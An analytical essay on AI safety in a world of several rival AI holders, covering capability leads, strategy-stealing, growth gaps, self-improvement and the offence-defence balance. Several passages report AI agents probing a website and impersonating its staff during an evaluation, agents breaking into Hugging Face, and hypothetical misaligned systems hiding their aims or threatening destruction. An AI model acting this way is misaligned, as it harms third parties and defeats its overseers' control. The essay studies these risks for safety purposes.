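# Safety in a world of many powerful AI systems, some misaligned or misused

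## The argument that many AI systems could keep one another in check

A multipolar AI world is one in which several companies or states control highly capable AI systems and none can overrule the rest. Some systems may pursue goals that their makers never wanted, and others will work for people who mean harm. AI safety researchers disagree about whether such a world could reach a lasting state in which no attacker succeeds and ordinary people keep a say in what happens. A popular answer is that it could, because well-behaved systems would outmatch the bad ones and keep them in check, roughly as police forces and armies do with criminals and hostile states today.

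An aligned AI is a system that reliably tries to do what its operators intend, whether they are good or bad people. A misaligned AI pursues goals its operators do not want, and it becomes a rogue AI once it runs outside the control of any person or organisation. A malicious actor is a person, group or state that deliberately uses AI to do serious harm. Attackers try to seize power or do mass harm and defenders try to prevent it. Either side may consist of people, AI systems or both. A holder is a company, state or group that controls a system at or near the highest level of capability. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to act over many steps with little supervision.

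### From one dominant system to several close rivals

Older writing on the subject often started from the idea that one AI project could pull far ahead of its rivals. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how such a project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage" and use it to form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022) sets out the reasoning. An AI project can grow without the waste of a large human organisation because its parts all share one goal. It also leaks less information because no part has a reason to defect. And if AI advances quickly from human-level ability to far beyond it, rivals have no time to copy the leader.

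Wu doubts that this amounts to domination. The leader's advantage over the rest matters only if it lasts long enough for the leader to use it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945, but even then it did not gain control of the world. Rivals also need only enough strength to resist, which usually takes less time to build than the strength to rule. The nuclear case is a single example, though, and Wu concedes to Bostrom that the doubts and scruples that hold back a human government might not hold back an AI system.

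So far the record looks more like close competition than a runaway lead. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives the median stay at the top as about seven weeks.

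The figure of 17 makes the contest look more open than it was, because it includes changes between models from the same company, such as when OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-5. Based on the release dates in Epoch AI's published table, only nine of the changes moved the lead from one company to another. The lead moved among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and OpenAI held it for about four fifths of the time. The margins were also small. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with 162.5 points against 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro, and the error range on each score is about six points wide. There is good evidence that several companies are close together, but often not enough to tell which one was ahead in a given month.

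The leading models were still close in the autumn. In September, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. The top score has been rising by 14 points a year, so a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November with a score of 65 on a different index, run by Artificial Analysis. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which took second place, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

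States are further apart than these companies. According to Epoch AI, every model that has led its index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter them, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

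An index of this kind has limits. Developers can tune a model to do well on particular tests, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and a score doesn't show how many copies of a model its holder can run. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, so a country a few months behind in models may be much further behind in machines to run them on. The best models of November 2026 are also still some way from the systems Bostrom had in mind. When Epoch tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four others on its own everyday work, none met the standard it sets for an employee.

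These scores also don't measure alignment. When the lead changes quickly, a misaligned leader would have rivals of almost equal ability available to contain it, whereas a single dominant system would not. But each new leader is also another chance for the most capable system to be misaligned, and there were 17 new leaders in 27 months.

### Three ways to come to harm

The most familiar danger is a misaligned AI. In October 2026, during an alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI said the agents accessed no private data. The case is an example of misalignment only if the people running the evaluation did not want the agents to attack an outside site. That seems the most likely reading, since Epoch AI wrote the event up as an incident.

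A malicious actor with an aligned AI is a different problem. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, and that OpenAI offers the model only to approved security customers. A browser's developers could use such a list to fix the flaws, but a criminal with the same model could use it to try to break into other people's computers, and the model would still be doing what its operator intends. Progress on alignment does not help with this and may make it worse, since a more reliable assistant is also more useful to criminals.

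Harm can also come from the way AI systems interact, without anyone intending it or any single system causing it. Suppose ten banks each tell an AI agent to sell a certain bond if its price drops by 5%. One sale pushes the price down far enough to set off the next, and within minutes the market has collapsed, although every agent followed its instructions and every bank had a sensible reason for giving them. Much simpler trading programs contributed to a similar collapse, the American "flash crash" of May 2010. Having good systems check bad ones would do little to prevent this kind of harm, because none of the systems involved is misaligned or misused.

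### What an equilibrium would be

People who expect a multipolar world to turn out well often say that it will reach an equilibrium. In game theory, an equilibrium is a state in which no party gains if it alone changes its conduct. Suppose two holders, A and B, can each either hold back or prepare to attack the other. The payoffs below are invented. A's payoff comes first in each cell, and higher numbers are better.

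| | B holds back | B prepares an attack |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A prepares an attack** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both hold back, each gets 4, and either would get only 3 by switching alone, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual preparation is also an equilibrium, because each gets 2 and either would get 0 by standing down alone. Showing that a good equilibrium exists is therefore a fairly weak result, since a bad one can also exist and the payoffs don't guarantee that the players will reach the good one.

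Whether restraint would survive a shock, such as a new weapon or a new entrant, depends on what each side expects of the other. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*. A then gets an average of 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from preparing an attack, so holding back is the better choice only while *p* is above two thirds. If a scare lowers A's confidence from 95% to 80%, A still holds back, B notices, and confidence recovers. If a worse scare lowers it to 50%, A starts to prepare, B does the same, and each ends up with 2 and no reason to stop. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, in the sense of returning after a shock, only if the shock is small.

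A new weapon can also change the payoffs, which is worse than spreading alarm. If it raised the value of attacking an unprepared rival from 3 to 5, mutual restraint would no longer be an equilibrium, however much A and B trusted each other.

A state can also be very stable and still be one that nobody should want. Mutual preparation is like that for A and B, who would both prefer the other cell. And the table has no row for anyone else. Wu describes a worst case in which several AI systems share power, none able to destroy the others, while people live first as slaves and later as a nuisance that the systems no longer need. Nothing about the balance among the systems would have to be unstable for that to happen. (Wu still concludes that many competing systems would probably be safer for people than one.)

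### The optimistic argument

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, has argued in talks and interviews that anyone who builds a dangerous AI will face many others with better ones. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI, develops the argument further in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). He claims that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea, for example, has an estimated arsenal of more than 50 nuclear bombs. A state with its present weapons might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but North Korea today is a pariah that ranks 178th in income per person. By the same reasoning, a lone superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed, but it might fail if it were one among many.

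Barak makes this more concrete by treating intelligence, roughly, as an amount of computing power that people can use for attack, defence or ordinary business. Order holds today because the resources that go into policing, defence and other ways of keeping the peace far exceed those of criminals, terrorists and rogue states. Better AI multiplies what both sides can do with their resources. It may not multiply them equally, so the ratio of defenders' to attackers' resources needed to keep order could shift, but he expects the shift to be finite. He also thinks that the difficulty of an attack rises faster than its size: killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones. He suspects that, in successful large attacks, more intelligence would often have helped the defender most. He writes that many such attacks, from Pearl Harbor to those of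 11 September 2001 and 7 October 2023, would not have happened if the attackers had been better at predicting the results, which mostly did not serve their aims.

Spelled out, the optimistic argument has five premises:

1. Aligned systems and their operators hold most of the capability in the world, and they go on holding it.
2. Those resources buy adequate protection, and buy it in time.
3. Aligned systems act against misaligned ones, and do not fail along with them or join them.
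4. Defenders deter the attackers that remain, satisfy them through trade, or stop them.
5. People keep their influence in the order that results.

The conclusion depends on all five steps. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. The steps aren't independent, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. With very good protection, for example, it matters less whether anyone can deter the last few attackers. Still, someone who finds every step plausible may be more confident in the conclusion than the steps justify.

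Whether defenders have most of the capability depends on who uses AI as well as on how it behaves. An aligned system working for a malicious actor adds to the attackers' capability, so defenders could still lack a majority even if every system were perfectly aligned.

Barak is less optimistic about protection than his headline claim suggests. He rejects Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that at some level of technology civilisation faces devastation by default. He expects aligned systems to discover dangerous techniques first, such as cheaper ways to make nuclear weapons, and so to give everyone time to prepare. But elsewhere his own essay includes an example of how slowly people can act on such a warning. Researchers knew in 1996 of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that nobody has tampered with a file. Practical attacks arrived in 2004, and many systems still relied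 on MD5 in 2020. Barak does not think markets will close gaps like this unaided, and he wants a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power always to go to safety research, monitoring and countermeasures. On this reading, the optimistic argument holds only if people arrange adequate protection.

Aligned systems can act against a misaligned one only if someone notices it. The blog post *AI Safety in the Presence of Multiple ASI Systems* describes a scenario in which nine laboratories build safe systems and a tenth does not. People look at the nine, conclude that the problem is solved and stop worrying, while the tenth system conceals its aims and follows a plan that may run for years. A safe majority could therefore make a misaligned system harder to detect. Systems might also share a flaw that makes them all vulnerable to the same trick, or cooperate in an attack, as OpenAI's agents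 did when they broke into the AI-hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026.

The North Korean example mainly concerns the attackers who remain, and it is weaker support than it first seems. Other states have not disarmed North Korea but live with it, partly because its rulers want to survive and have something to lose. Neither may be true of a terrorist group or a rogue AI. *AI Safety in the Presence of Multiple ASI Systems* describes a harder case, in which Russia rushes to build its own system, comes to trust it, and gradually hands over its administration and surveillance until the system runs the country. Outsiders cannot inspect a nuclear power against its will. They might have far more computing power than this "zombie state" and still have no safe way to remove it.

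In that scenario, people also lose their influence before any fighting starts. Barak's reasoning about attackers and defenders does not cover this loss, and he sets some related harms aside at the start, saying that technical means alone cannot deal with government mass surveillance or with AI that strengthens authoritarian rule.

### The survivorship objection

Much of the argument's appeal comes from comparison with familiar systems. Forests, markets and the community of nations all contain many parties with conflicting aims, and most of those parties seem to get by, so it is natural to expect the same of many AI systems.

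However, the systems we can observe today are the ones that have lasted. Groups of competitors that never settled down either disappeared or lost members until the rest could coexist, so a survey of present-day forests and markets would find mostly balance even if balance were a rare outcome. This is survivorship bias. Judging a new business's chances by interviewing the owners of old ones is the same mistake, because it leaves out the start-ups that failed, which are the majority. After the Nile perch reached Lake Victoria, hundreds of species of cichlid, a family of small fish, went extinct or nearly did. The brown tree snake wiped out most of Guam's native forest birds. Both places still have ecosystems, which could look balanced to a visitor who didn't know their history.

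Those two cases are closer to the situation with AI than a mature forest is, because in each of them a powerful newcomer entered a system that had formed without it. They also show that a system can reach an equilibrium that doesn't include its original inhabitants, who in a world of advanced AI are people.

Another reason to distrust the comparison with human society is that people cooperate partly because no one can do much alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers, farmers and engineers. An AI system that could copy itself and run many machines at once would need partners far less, and so would a small group of people who controlled one. A world with such systems might therefore lack some of what keeps human societies in balance.

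This removes one piece of evidence for the argument, but it doesn't show that a world of many AI systems would collapse. The loss matters more to versions of the argument that relied more on that evidence. The claim that "it has always worked out before" has very little support left. Barak loses some of the support he draws from the present world order, but his claim about relative resources describes a mechanism that could be right whatever the history of forests and fish. Whether it is right depends on the share of capability that defenders keep and the resources they need to counter a given amount used for attack.

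## Whether a majority of resources remains a majority

The first premise of the optimistic argument is that aligned systems and their operators hold most of the world's capability and will keep it. The claim that they will keep it is harder to defend. A start-up with 1% of a market sometimes ends up with most of it, even though the incumbents had more money, staff and customers at the start. Anyone who relies on the premise needs a reason to think that misaligned systems with a small share of capability couldn't do the same.

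Paul Christiano (2019) stated the usual reason for expecting a majority of resources to remain a majority in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, then looked for ways it could fail. Suppose misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The assumption is that for any strategy the misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a comparable strategy that would win them a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning influence they can decide how to use later. If so, people can expect to keep about 99% of the influence.

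The name comes from a proof about board games. In some games where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. The proof only requires that the method be available to both players, so neither has to watch the other and imitate them.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* points out that humanity holds all the power today. Humanity would therefore have to give some up irreversibly before unaligned AI could hold Christiano's 1%. This means his example starts after someone has made a mistake, such as releasing a system they wrongly believed to be aligned.

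### The symmetry argument

Christiano took the argument from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a share of zero or more, and the shares add up to one. The shares may also depend on a fact about the world that nobody knows. The game is symmetric if shares depend on what players do and not on who they are, so that two players who swapped actions would also swap shares.

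Divide the world's resources equally among 100 players, one a misaligned AI and 99 of them groups of people. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The AI settles on a strategy, which may involve choosing at random among several actions.
2. Each of the 99 groups adopts the same strategy and makes its own random choices independently.
3. All 100 players are now doing the same thing in a game that treats them alike, so each expects the same share.
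4. The shares add up to one, so each player expects 1% and people together expect 99%.

This works whatever the unknown fact turns out to be, so people don't need to guess it better than the AI does. They don't need to keep secrets better either. A small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, but each of the 99 groups needs only as much internal coordination as the AI has.

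Taylor's general theorem says that a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total, for any whole number *k* above one. A coalition with 99% of the players is sure of 99%, but one with 60% is sure of only half. A reader of her post found that this limit is real, and that a majority can even lose a symmetric game. Suppose five players each choose red or blue, everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, and the smaller group splits the money. If two players team up and choose different colours, the other three lose at least 50 cents between them whatever they do. Two of the three can copy the pair and do just as well, but the third then has nobody to pair with and pays for everyone's winnings.

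A high expected share can also come with a risk of losing everything. In a winner-take-all contest, 100 equal players with the same strategy would each have a 1% chance of winning. If people controlled 99 of those players, their expected share would be 99% of the total, but they would have a 1% chance of being left with nothing. If ten misaligned systems, each with a 1% chance of winning, forced such contests one after another, the chance that at least one of them would win would be almost 10%.

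The theorem favours whichever side is in the majority. Taylor calls it good news if most powerful AI systems turn out to be aligned, but a misaligned majority could use the same result against people. She also shows that in some symmetric games a majority can take nearly everything, so a minority has no general way to protect itself.

For the argument to apply to the real world, people must be able to find the strategy and carry it out as well as the AI can. The total must be fixed, so that nobody can gain by threatening to destroy it. People must also care about little besides their share of influence. Taylor thought copying would be difficult because how an agent should gain resources depends on where it is and what it has, so people would need to copy the way it turns circumstances into a plan. She did not know how to infer that from another agent's behaviour.

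### Where the conditions break

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and thinks the most important is a failure of alignment. If developers can build very capable systems but can't choose their goals, building one is an excellent strategy for whatever goal such systems happen to end up with. If they all wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, for example, building one would help only people who wanted that too.

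Other items on the list also make some goals easier to pursue than others. Effective institutions might be easier to build around measurable targets, which would give those targets an advantage over what people actually care about. People can lose influence to their own institutions even without misaligned AI. A simple ideology might be easier to spread than a complicated set of values, in which case its supporters could win converts by methods that don't work for anyone else. Coordination is also easier around a simple goal. Copies of one system with one aim have little to disagree about, while the 99 groups of people in Taylor's game would include rival companies, governments and voters.

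The requirement of a fixed total fails whenever someone can destroy part of what they are competing for. Christiano imagines a world in which 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and the 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority can't make the same threat effectively, because if the world were destroyed, the minority would lose only its 1% share and the majority would lose 99%.

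Risky technology creates the same problem without any threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new technology has a 5% chance of destroying the world and otherwise raises its user's share of resources to 10%. Using it would raise a misaligned AI's expected share from 1% to 9.5%, a very good bet if the AI cares only about its share. People with 99% would lose by taking a 5% risk of destruction even if success gave them the whole world, because their expected share would fall to 95%. Christiano has in mind agents that don't care whether the world survives, but here a small player would take the risk even if it did care, because it has less to lose.

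A bigger majority helps little in these cases. An agent with 0.1% of resources gains as much from threatening to destroy the world as one with 1%, provided it has the means to carry out the threat. How many resources that takes depends on the balance between attack and defence.

The last condition fails because people want to live, and to live among other people. A misaligned AI could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on. People may be unable to make an equivalent threat, although Christiano notes that machines are vulnerable too because they rely on complicated infrastructure. If an AI defines its goal as "whatever this person wants", an attacker could also change that goal by manipulating the person. The person could avoid manipulation by cutting off contact with almost everyone, but few people would accept that, and a system with a fixed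 goal wouldn't need this isolation.

Despite these possible failures, Christiano still considered the assumption a plausible default, partly because many ways of gaining influence come down to acquiring resources, and an aligned AI can use the same methods as a misaligned one to earn money for a different owner. Some readers thought his list made a good case against it. The assumption is probably best treated as something people could bring closer to the truth. Better alignment and coordination would remove some of the failures, but not those that arise because people need food and air.

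### Strategies that people do not understand

In the discussion under Christiano's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that the kind of aligned AI Christiano wanted to build could not steal strategies. Christiano's approach was to build systems that follow their users' wishes about the near future, including the wish to stay in control, and leave long-term goals to people. A misaligned AI has no such limit and can plan decades ahead with superhuman skill. If the aligned system has to rely on its user to recognise which resources will matter later, it will act on the user's mistakes.

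Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. A player may see that the program is taking the better squares but be able to respond only by handing every move to a program of their own. That would work in chess, but in the real world it would mean giving up the control that the aligned AI was supposed to preserve.

Christiano replied that he expected the aligned AI to find its plans by whatever method its rival used, rather than by watching the rival and copying it. A user could ask it to make money and keep the money under the user's control, or more broadly to gain influence that the user could direct later. An AI smart enough to follow the discussion would also know that its user wanted it to keep up. If other agents were gathering resources that the user would regard as more useful, the AI would serve the user better by gathering them too. Dai was not satisfied, because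 an AI can know that a rival is doing better without knowing how to match it while leaving the user in charge.

The disagreement depends on what it means for a user to stay in control of a plan they cannot follow. Christiano accepted that the user might not be able to tell whether they were in control, so the AI would have to work from what the user would mean by "control" after thinking it through. That avoids Dai's chess problem, but it requires the AI to get a difficult idea right and act on it for years in situations where nobody can check. Users could instead restrict their systems to plans they understand, but a misaligned AI would then have strategies that those users couldn't use.

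### How quickly a small share can grow

If a misaligned minority uses its resources better than the majority does, the size of the difference determines how long the majority remains a majority. Suppose that the majority's resources grow at a continuously compounded rate *g* and the minority's at *g* + *d*. If the majority starts with 99 times as much, it has 99*e*^(−*dt*) times as much after *t* years, and the two sides are equal when *t* = ln(99)/*d*. Since ln(99) is about 4.6, the minority catches up in about 92 years with an advantage of five percentage points a year, or in about nine years with an advantage of 50 points.

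| Minority's starting share | Years to parity, 5-point gap | 50-point gap | 200-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 138 | 14 | 3.5 |
| 1% | 92 | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 44 | 4.4 | 1.1 |

Cutting the minority's starting share from 1% to 0.1% increases the time to parity by about 50%, while cutting the growth gap tenfold makes it ten times as long. If the gap persists after parity, a minority that started at 1% will take as long to grow from 50% to 99% as it took to reach 50%.

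One possible cause of a gap in growth rates is the cost of keeping a system aligned, often called the alignment tax. Careful holders pay for testing and monitoring, wait for people to approve important actions, and leave some profitable abilities switched off. A one-off cost is fairly harmless. If aligned systems were always 20% less productive but improved at the same pace, the majority's advantage would fall from 99 to 1 to about 79 to 1 and stay there. A cost that slows growth is more serious. Suppose both sides could grow by 50% a year if they reinvested everything, but the careful side spends a tenth of what it could reinvest on safety. The gap is then five points, and the minority would catch up in 92 years. If advanced AI raised the possible growth rate to 500% a year, spending the same tenth would open a gap of 50 points. An alignment tax that only some holders pay therefore becomes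 more dangerous as the economy grows faster.

People also want to spend resources on living well now, while a misaligned AI without that wish could invest those resources in growth. But a rogue AI that has to hide would struggle to rent data centres, sign contracts or borrow money. People who found it could also shut it down, which Taylor's theorem leaves out. The majority's resources could easily grow faster than the minority's, and the minority's share would then shrink.

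### One holder pulling decisively ahead

The result is much more worrying if the gap in growth rates widens over time. If the gap starts at five percentage points a year, as in the slow case, and doubles every year, the minority catches up after about six years instead of 92. There is also little warning, since the minority still has less than 3% of resources after four years.

AI research is the most obvious place for this to happen, because a better AI can help build the next one. If one holder's systems improved themselves in this way while everyone else relied on older methods, the others could not copy its strategy without the systems they lacked. If those systems were misaligned, or their holder meant harm, the well-behaved systems might soon be less powerful despite outnumbering them.

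In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when such feedback would speed up progress without more researchers or computing power. They separate the efficiency of AI algorithms from the capability of the models those algorithms produce. Better algorithms affect later research directly, usually by leaving harder discoveries to make, and indirectly, by producing more capable models that help with the research. When algorithms become 1% better, the direct effect changes algorithmic improvement per month by *a*%, and model capability rises by *c*%. Each 1% gain in capability raises improvement per month by *b*%. Progress keeps accelerating on its own if *a* + *bc* is greater than one.

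With invented values of 0.4 for *a*, 0.5 for *b* and 0.8 for *c*, the sum is 0.8, and progress slows unless people add more researchers or machines. If *b* rises to 0.9, the sum is 1.12, and each improvement makes the next come proportionally faster. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, *a* alone is well below one. An acceleration therefore depends mostly on how much AI helps with AI research, and a shortage of computing power for experiments, good data or human judgement could limit that help.

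Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their model, the acceleration sustains itself if each point gained on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a figure of about 9% since coding agents appeared, and it has been rising. Compounded over the 14 points that the frontier gains in a year, 9% makes research a little over three times as productive, and 15% makes it about seven times as productive. On this estimate, the acceleration is too weak to sustain itself, but a few years of rising returns could bring it to the threshold.

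The estimate depends on the accuracy of the reports behind it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. But writing code is only part of research. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* adds that the company's developers were producing eight times as much code as before coding agents, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. When Anthropic surveyed 130 employees in March 2026, their median estimate was that its Mythos Preview model made them four times as productive, which Anthropic also thought was too high. If engineers elsewhere overestimate their gains in the same way, the true figure is below 9%.

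Two of the paper's authors called their calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, in a note on the website of METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR (2026) also reviewed the research-automation part of Anthropic's February risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. The reviewers thought the staff survey behind the conclusion provided little evidence about the overall risk. They also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. Weak survey evidence therefore makes it harder for a company to show that an acceleration isn't coming, as well as counting against people who expect one.

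Assuming more automation produces a more alarming result. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a world in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. In the model, growth becomes infinite within six years, because automation speeds up research and the extra output funds more research. This doesn't conflict with the result from Cunningham and colleagues, who studied present-day AI. The simulation explores what might follow from full automation of software research, but doesn't estimate when that will happen.

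Even a self-sustaining acceleration would not necessarily put one holder far ahead of the others. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) treats improvements a little like infections, with a reproduction number that compares the extra research productivity an improvement brings with the rate at which research gets harder. Improvements build on one another when this number is above one, and their effects fade when it is below one. The number can be above one for a whole industry and below one for every company in it, because companies learn from one another's publications, hire one another's staff and use one another's tools.

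Suppose that, after allowing for research getting harder, each improvement at one of two similar companies leads to further improvements 0.6 times its size at that company and 0.5 times its size at the rival. Each company alone has a reproduction number of 0.6, so its progress slows down. Together they have 1.1, so their progress accelerates. But Burtsev's equations also imply that the reproduction number for the gap between them is 0.6 minus 0.5, or 0.1, so a lead fades quickly. A lead widens only if an improvement's effect at the company that made it exceeds its effect at the rival by more than the improvement's own size.

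The research cycle also limits how fast gains can build on each other. An improvement has to go into a new model before it can help with the next round of research, and adding researchers or computers cannot make the feedback faster than this cycle allows. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a small gain would take at least ten months to double, though a holder that shortened the cycle could move faster. Gains in AI research might also do little for other kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow skill at improving algorithms from broad abilities that matter to the economy, and a holder could improve quickly at the first without gaining much of the world's resources.

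The short leads that Epoch AI recorded between 2024 and 2026 fit a field in which improvements spread quickly, but they are weaker evidence about what comes next. Burtsev points out that progress can be fast without feeding on itself, and that self-feeding progress can look ordinary at first. The spread also depends on choices that companies could change. If each of the two companies in the example fed back 1.1 to itself and 0.5 to the other, both would accelerate and leads would still fade. If they stopped publishing, restricted access to their models and held on to their staff until the 0.5 fell to 0.05, the feedback on the gap between them would rise from 0.6 to 1.05, and whichever company was ahead would begin to pull away.

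## Whether attack or defence has the advantage

The offence-defence balance is the amount a defender must spend to cancel one dollar of attack. The optimistic argument's second premise, that defenders' resources will provide adequate protection in time, depends heavily on this amount. If defenders held 99% of the world's capability, they would have far more than enough at two dollars, but not enough at 200.

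The balance between attack and defence also affects whether parties that want peace can have it. The political scientist Robert Jervis made the classic case in his 1978 article "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma". According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, he argued that states with compatible goals can still end up at war, because much of what one state does to protect itself makes the others less safe. For example, a state might use AI to search foreign networks for signs of a coming attack. Harvard's Belfer Center warns that the other side can easily mistake defensive spying for something more hostile.

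Suppose state A adds 100 units of AI-run forces to protect itself. If defence costs less than attack, its rival, state B, might need only 50 more units to feel as safe as before. A would respond with 25, and the increases would keep shrinking, with the combined total approaching 200 units. If attack costs less, and each side has to respond with one and a half times the other's last increase, the fifth increase is over 500 units. The race stops only when one side runs out of money or strikes first. States are therefore more likely to keep showing restraint after a scare when defence costs less than attack.

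*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a little arming is then enough to keep the peace. They do worst when the balance is at some middle level. They do slightly better than that when attack has a very large advantage, but this is not very reassuring if one war could kill most people.

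### How the balance changes with spending

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the balance between attack and defence can change as both sides spend more, even if neither gets ahead of the other. People often talk about the balance as a fixed ratio instead, such as three dollars of attack for each dollar of defence. One of the paper's examples of a changing balance is the search for "zero days", software flaws that an attacker knows about and the developer doesn't.

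Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them, and the defender finds and fixes *D*. If the two searches are independent, each flaw that the attacker finds has a chance of (*N* − *D*)/*N* of still being open, so the attacker ends up with *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N* usable flaws on average. For a program with ten flaws and two sides that search equally hard, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
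|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides search more for flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because two people who each find one flaw in ten will rarely find the same one. Once both sides find more than half the flaws, the defender has already fixed most of the extra ones the attacker finds. In a system with ten flaws, to expect one usable flaw, the attacker must find two if the defender has fixed five, five if the defender has fixed eight, and all ten if the defender has fixed nine.

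Better AI tools let both sides find more flaws for the same money, which in this model has the same effect as both sides spending more. Whether that helps the defender depends on how many flaws there are. If a large program has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 100, the attacker can still use 99 of them. Better tools would keep helping the attacker until each side found 5,000, which would take a fiftyfold improvement.

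The model treats the number of flaws as fixed, but programmers add new ones all the time, and coding agents that write more code may add them faster. A defender gets to the bottom of the table only by fixing flaws faster than new ones appear. The model also assumes that the attacker and defender search independently, but if they use similar AI systems, they may well find similar flaws. If both found the same five flaws out of ten, the attacker would have none left instead of 2.5, provided the defender's fixes reached users first. Garfinkel and Dafoe agree that such overlap favours the defender. It also makes a head start for defenders more valuable.

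All of this assumes that defenders make the effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that an attacker who spends something always has an advantage over a defender who spends nothing. A hospital that never updates its software is at *D* = 0, where an attacker can use every flaw it finds, so better tools for finding flaws only make the hospital less safe. The world's total spending on defence could therefore be more than enough while many of the places that need it remain vulnerable.

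### Software

A reasonable starting guess is that attackers have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in software. It is less clear who has the advantage in persuasion, and for physical attack it depends on the weapons and terrain. For software at least, there is now a good deal of evidence to test this guess.

Specialists disagreed about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in software long before AI agents could break into computer systems. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* describes an advantage for attackers that has lasted for decades, while the Belfer Center objects to calling all of cyberspace "offense dominant", because the balance differs between particular operations, goals and opponents. Both could be right, because a given bank may be very hard to rob, but an attacker who finds a flaw in a common program can use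 it against thousands of victims, most of them easier targets than the bank. Lawfare proposes that defenders copy this advantage of scale. For example, a developer who automatically sends a fix to every user also protects hospitals that would never have installed it themselves.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how much of a cyberattack AI can carry out by itself. In one test, an agent starts with access to a simulated company network and has to take it over completely. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the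 next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

About a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer Mythos version also completed a second simulated attack in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that attack before.

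AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks, measured in expert working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether their results marked a faster trend, partly because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the new models completed nearly all of them.

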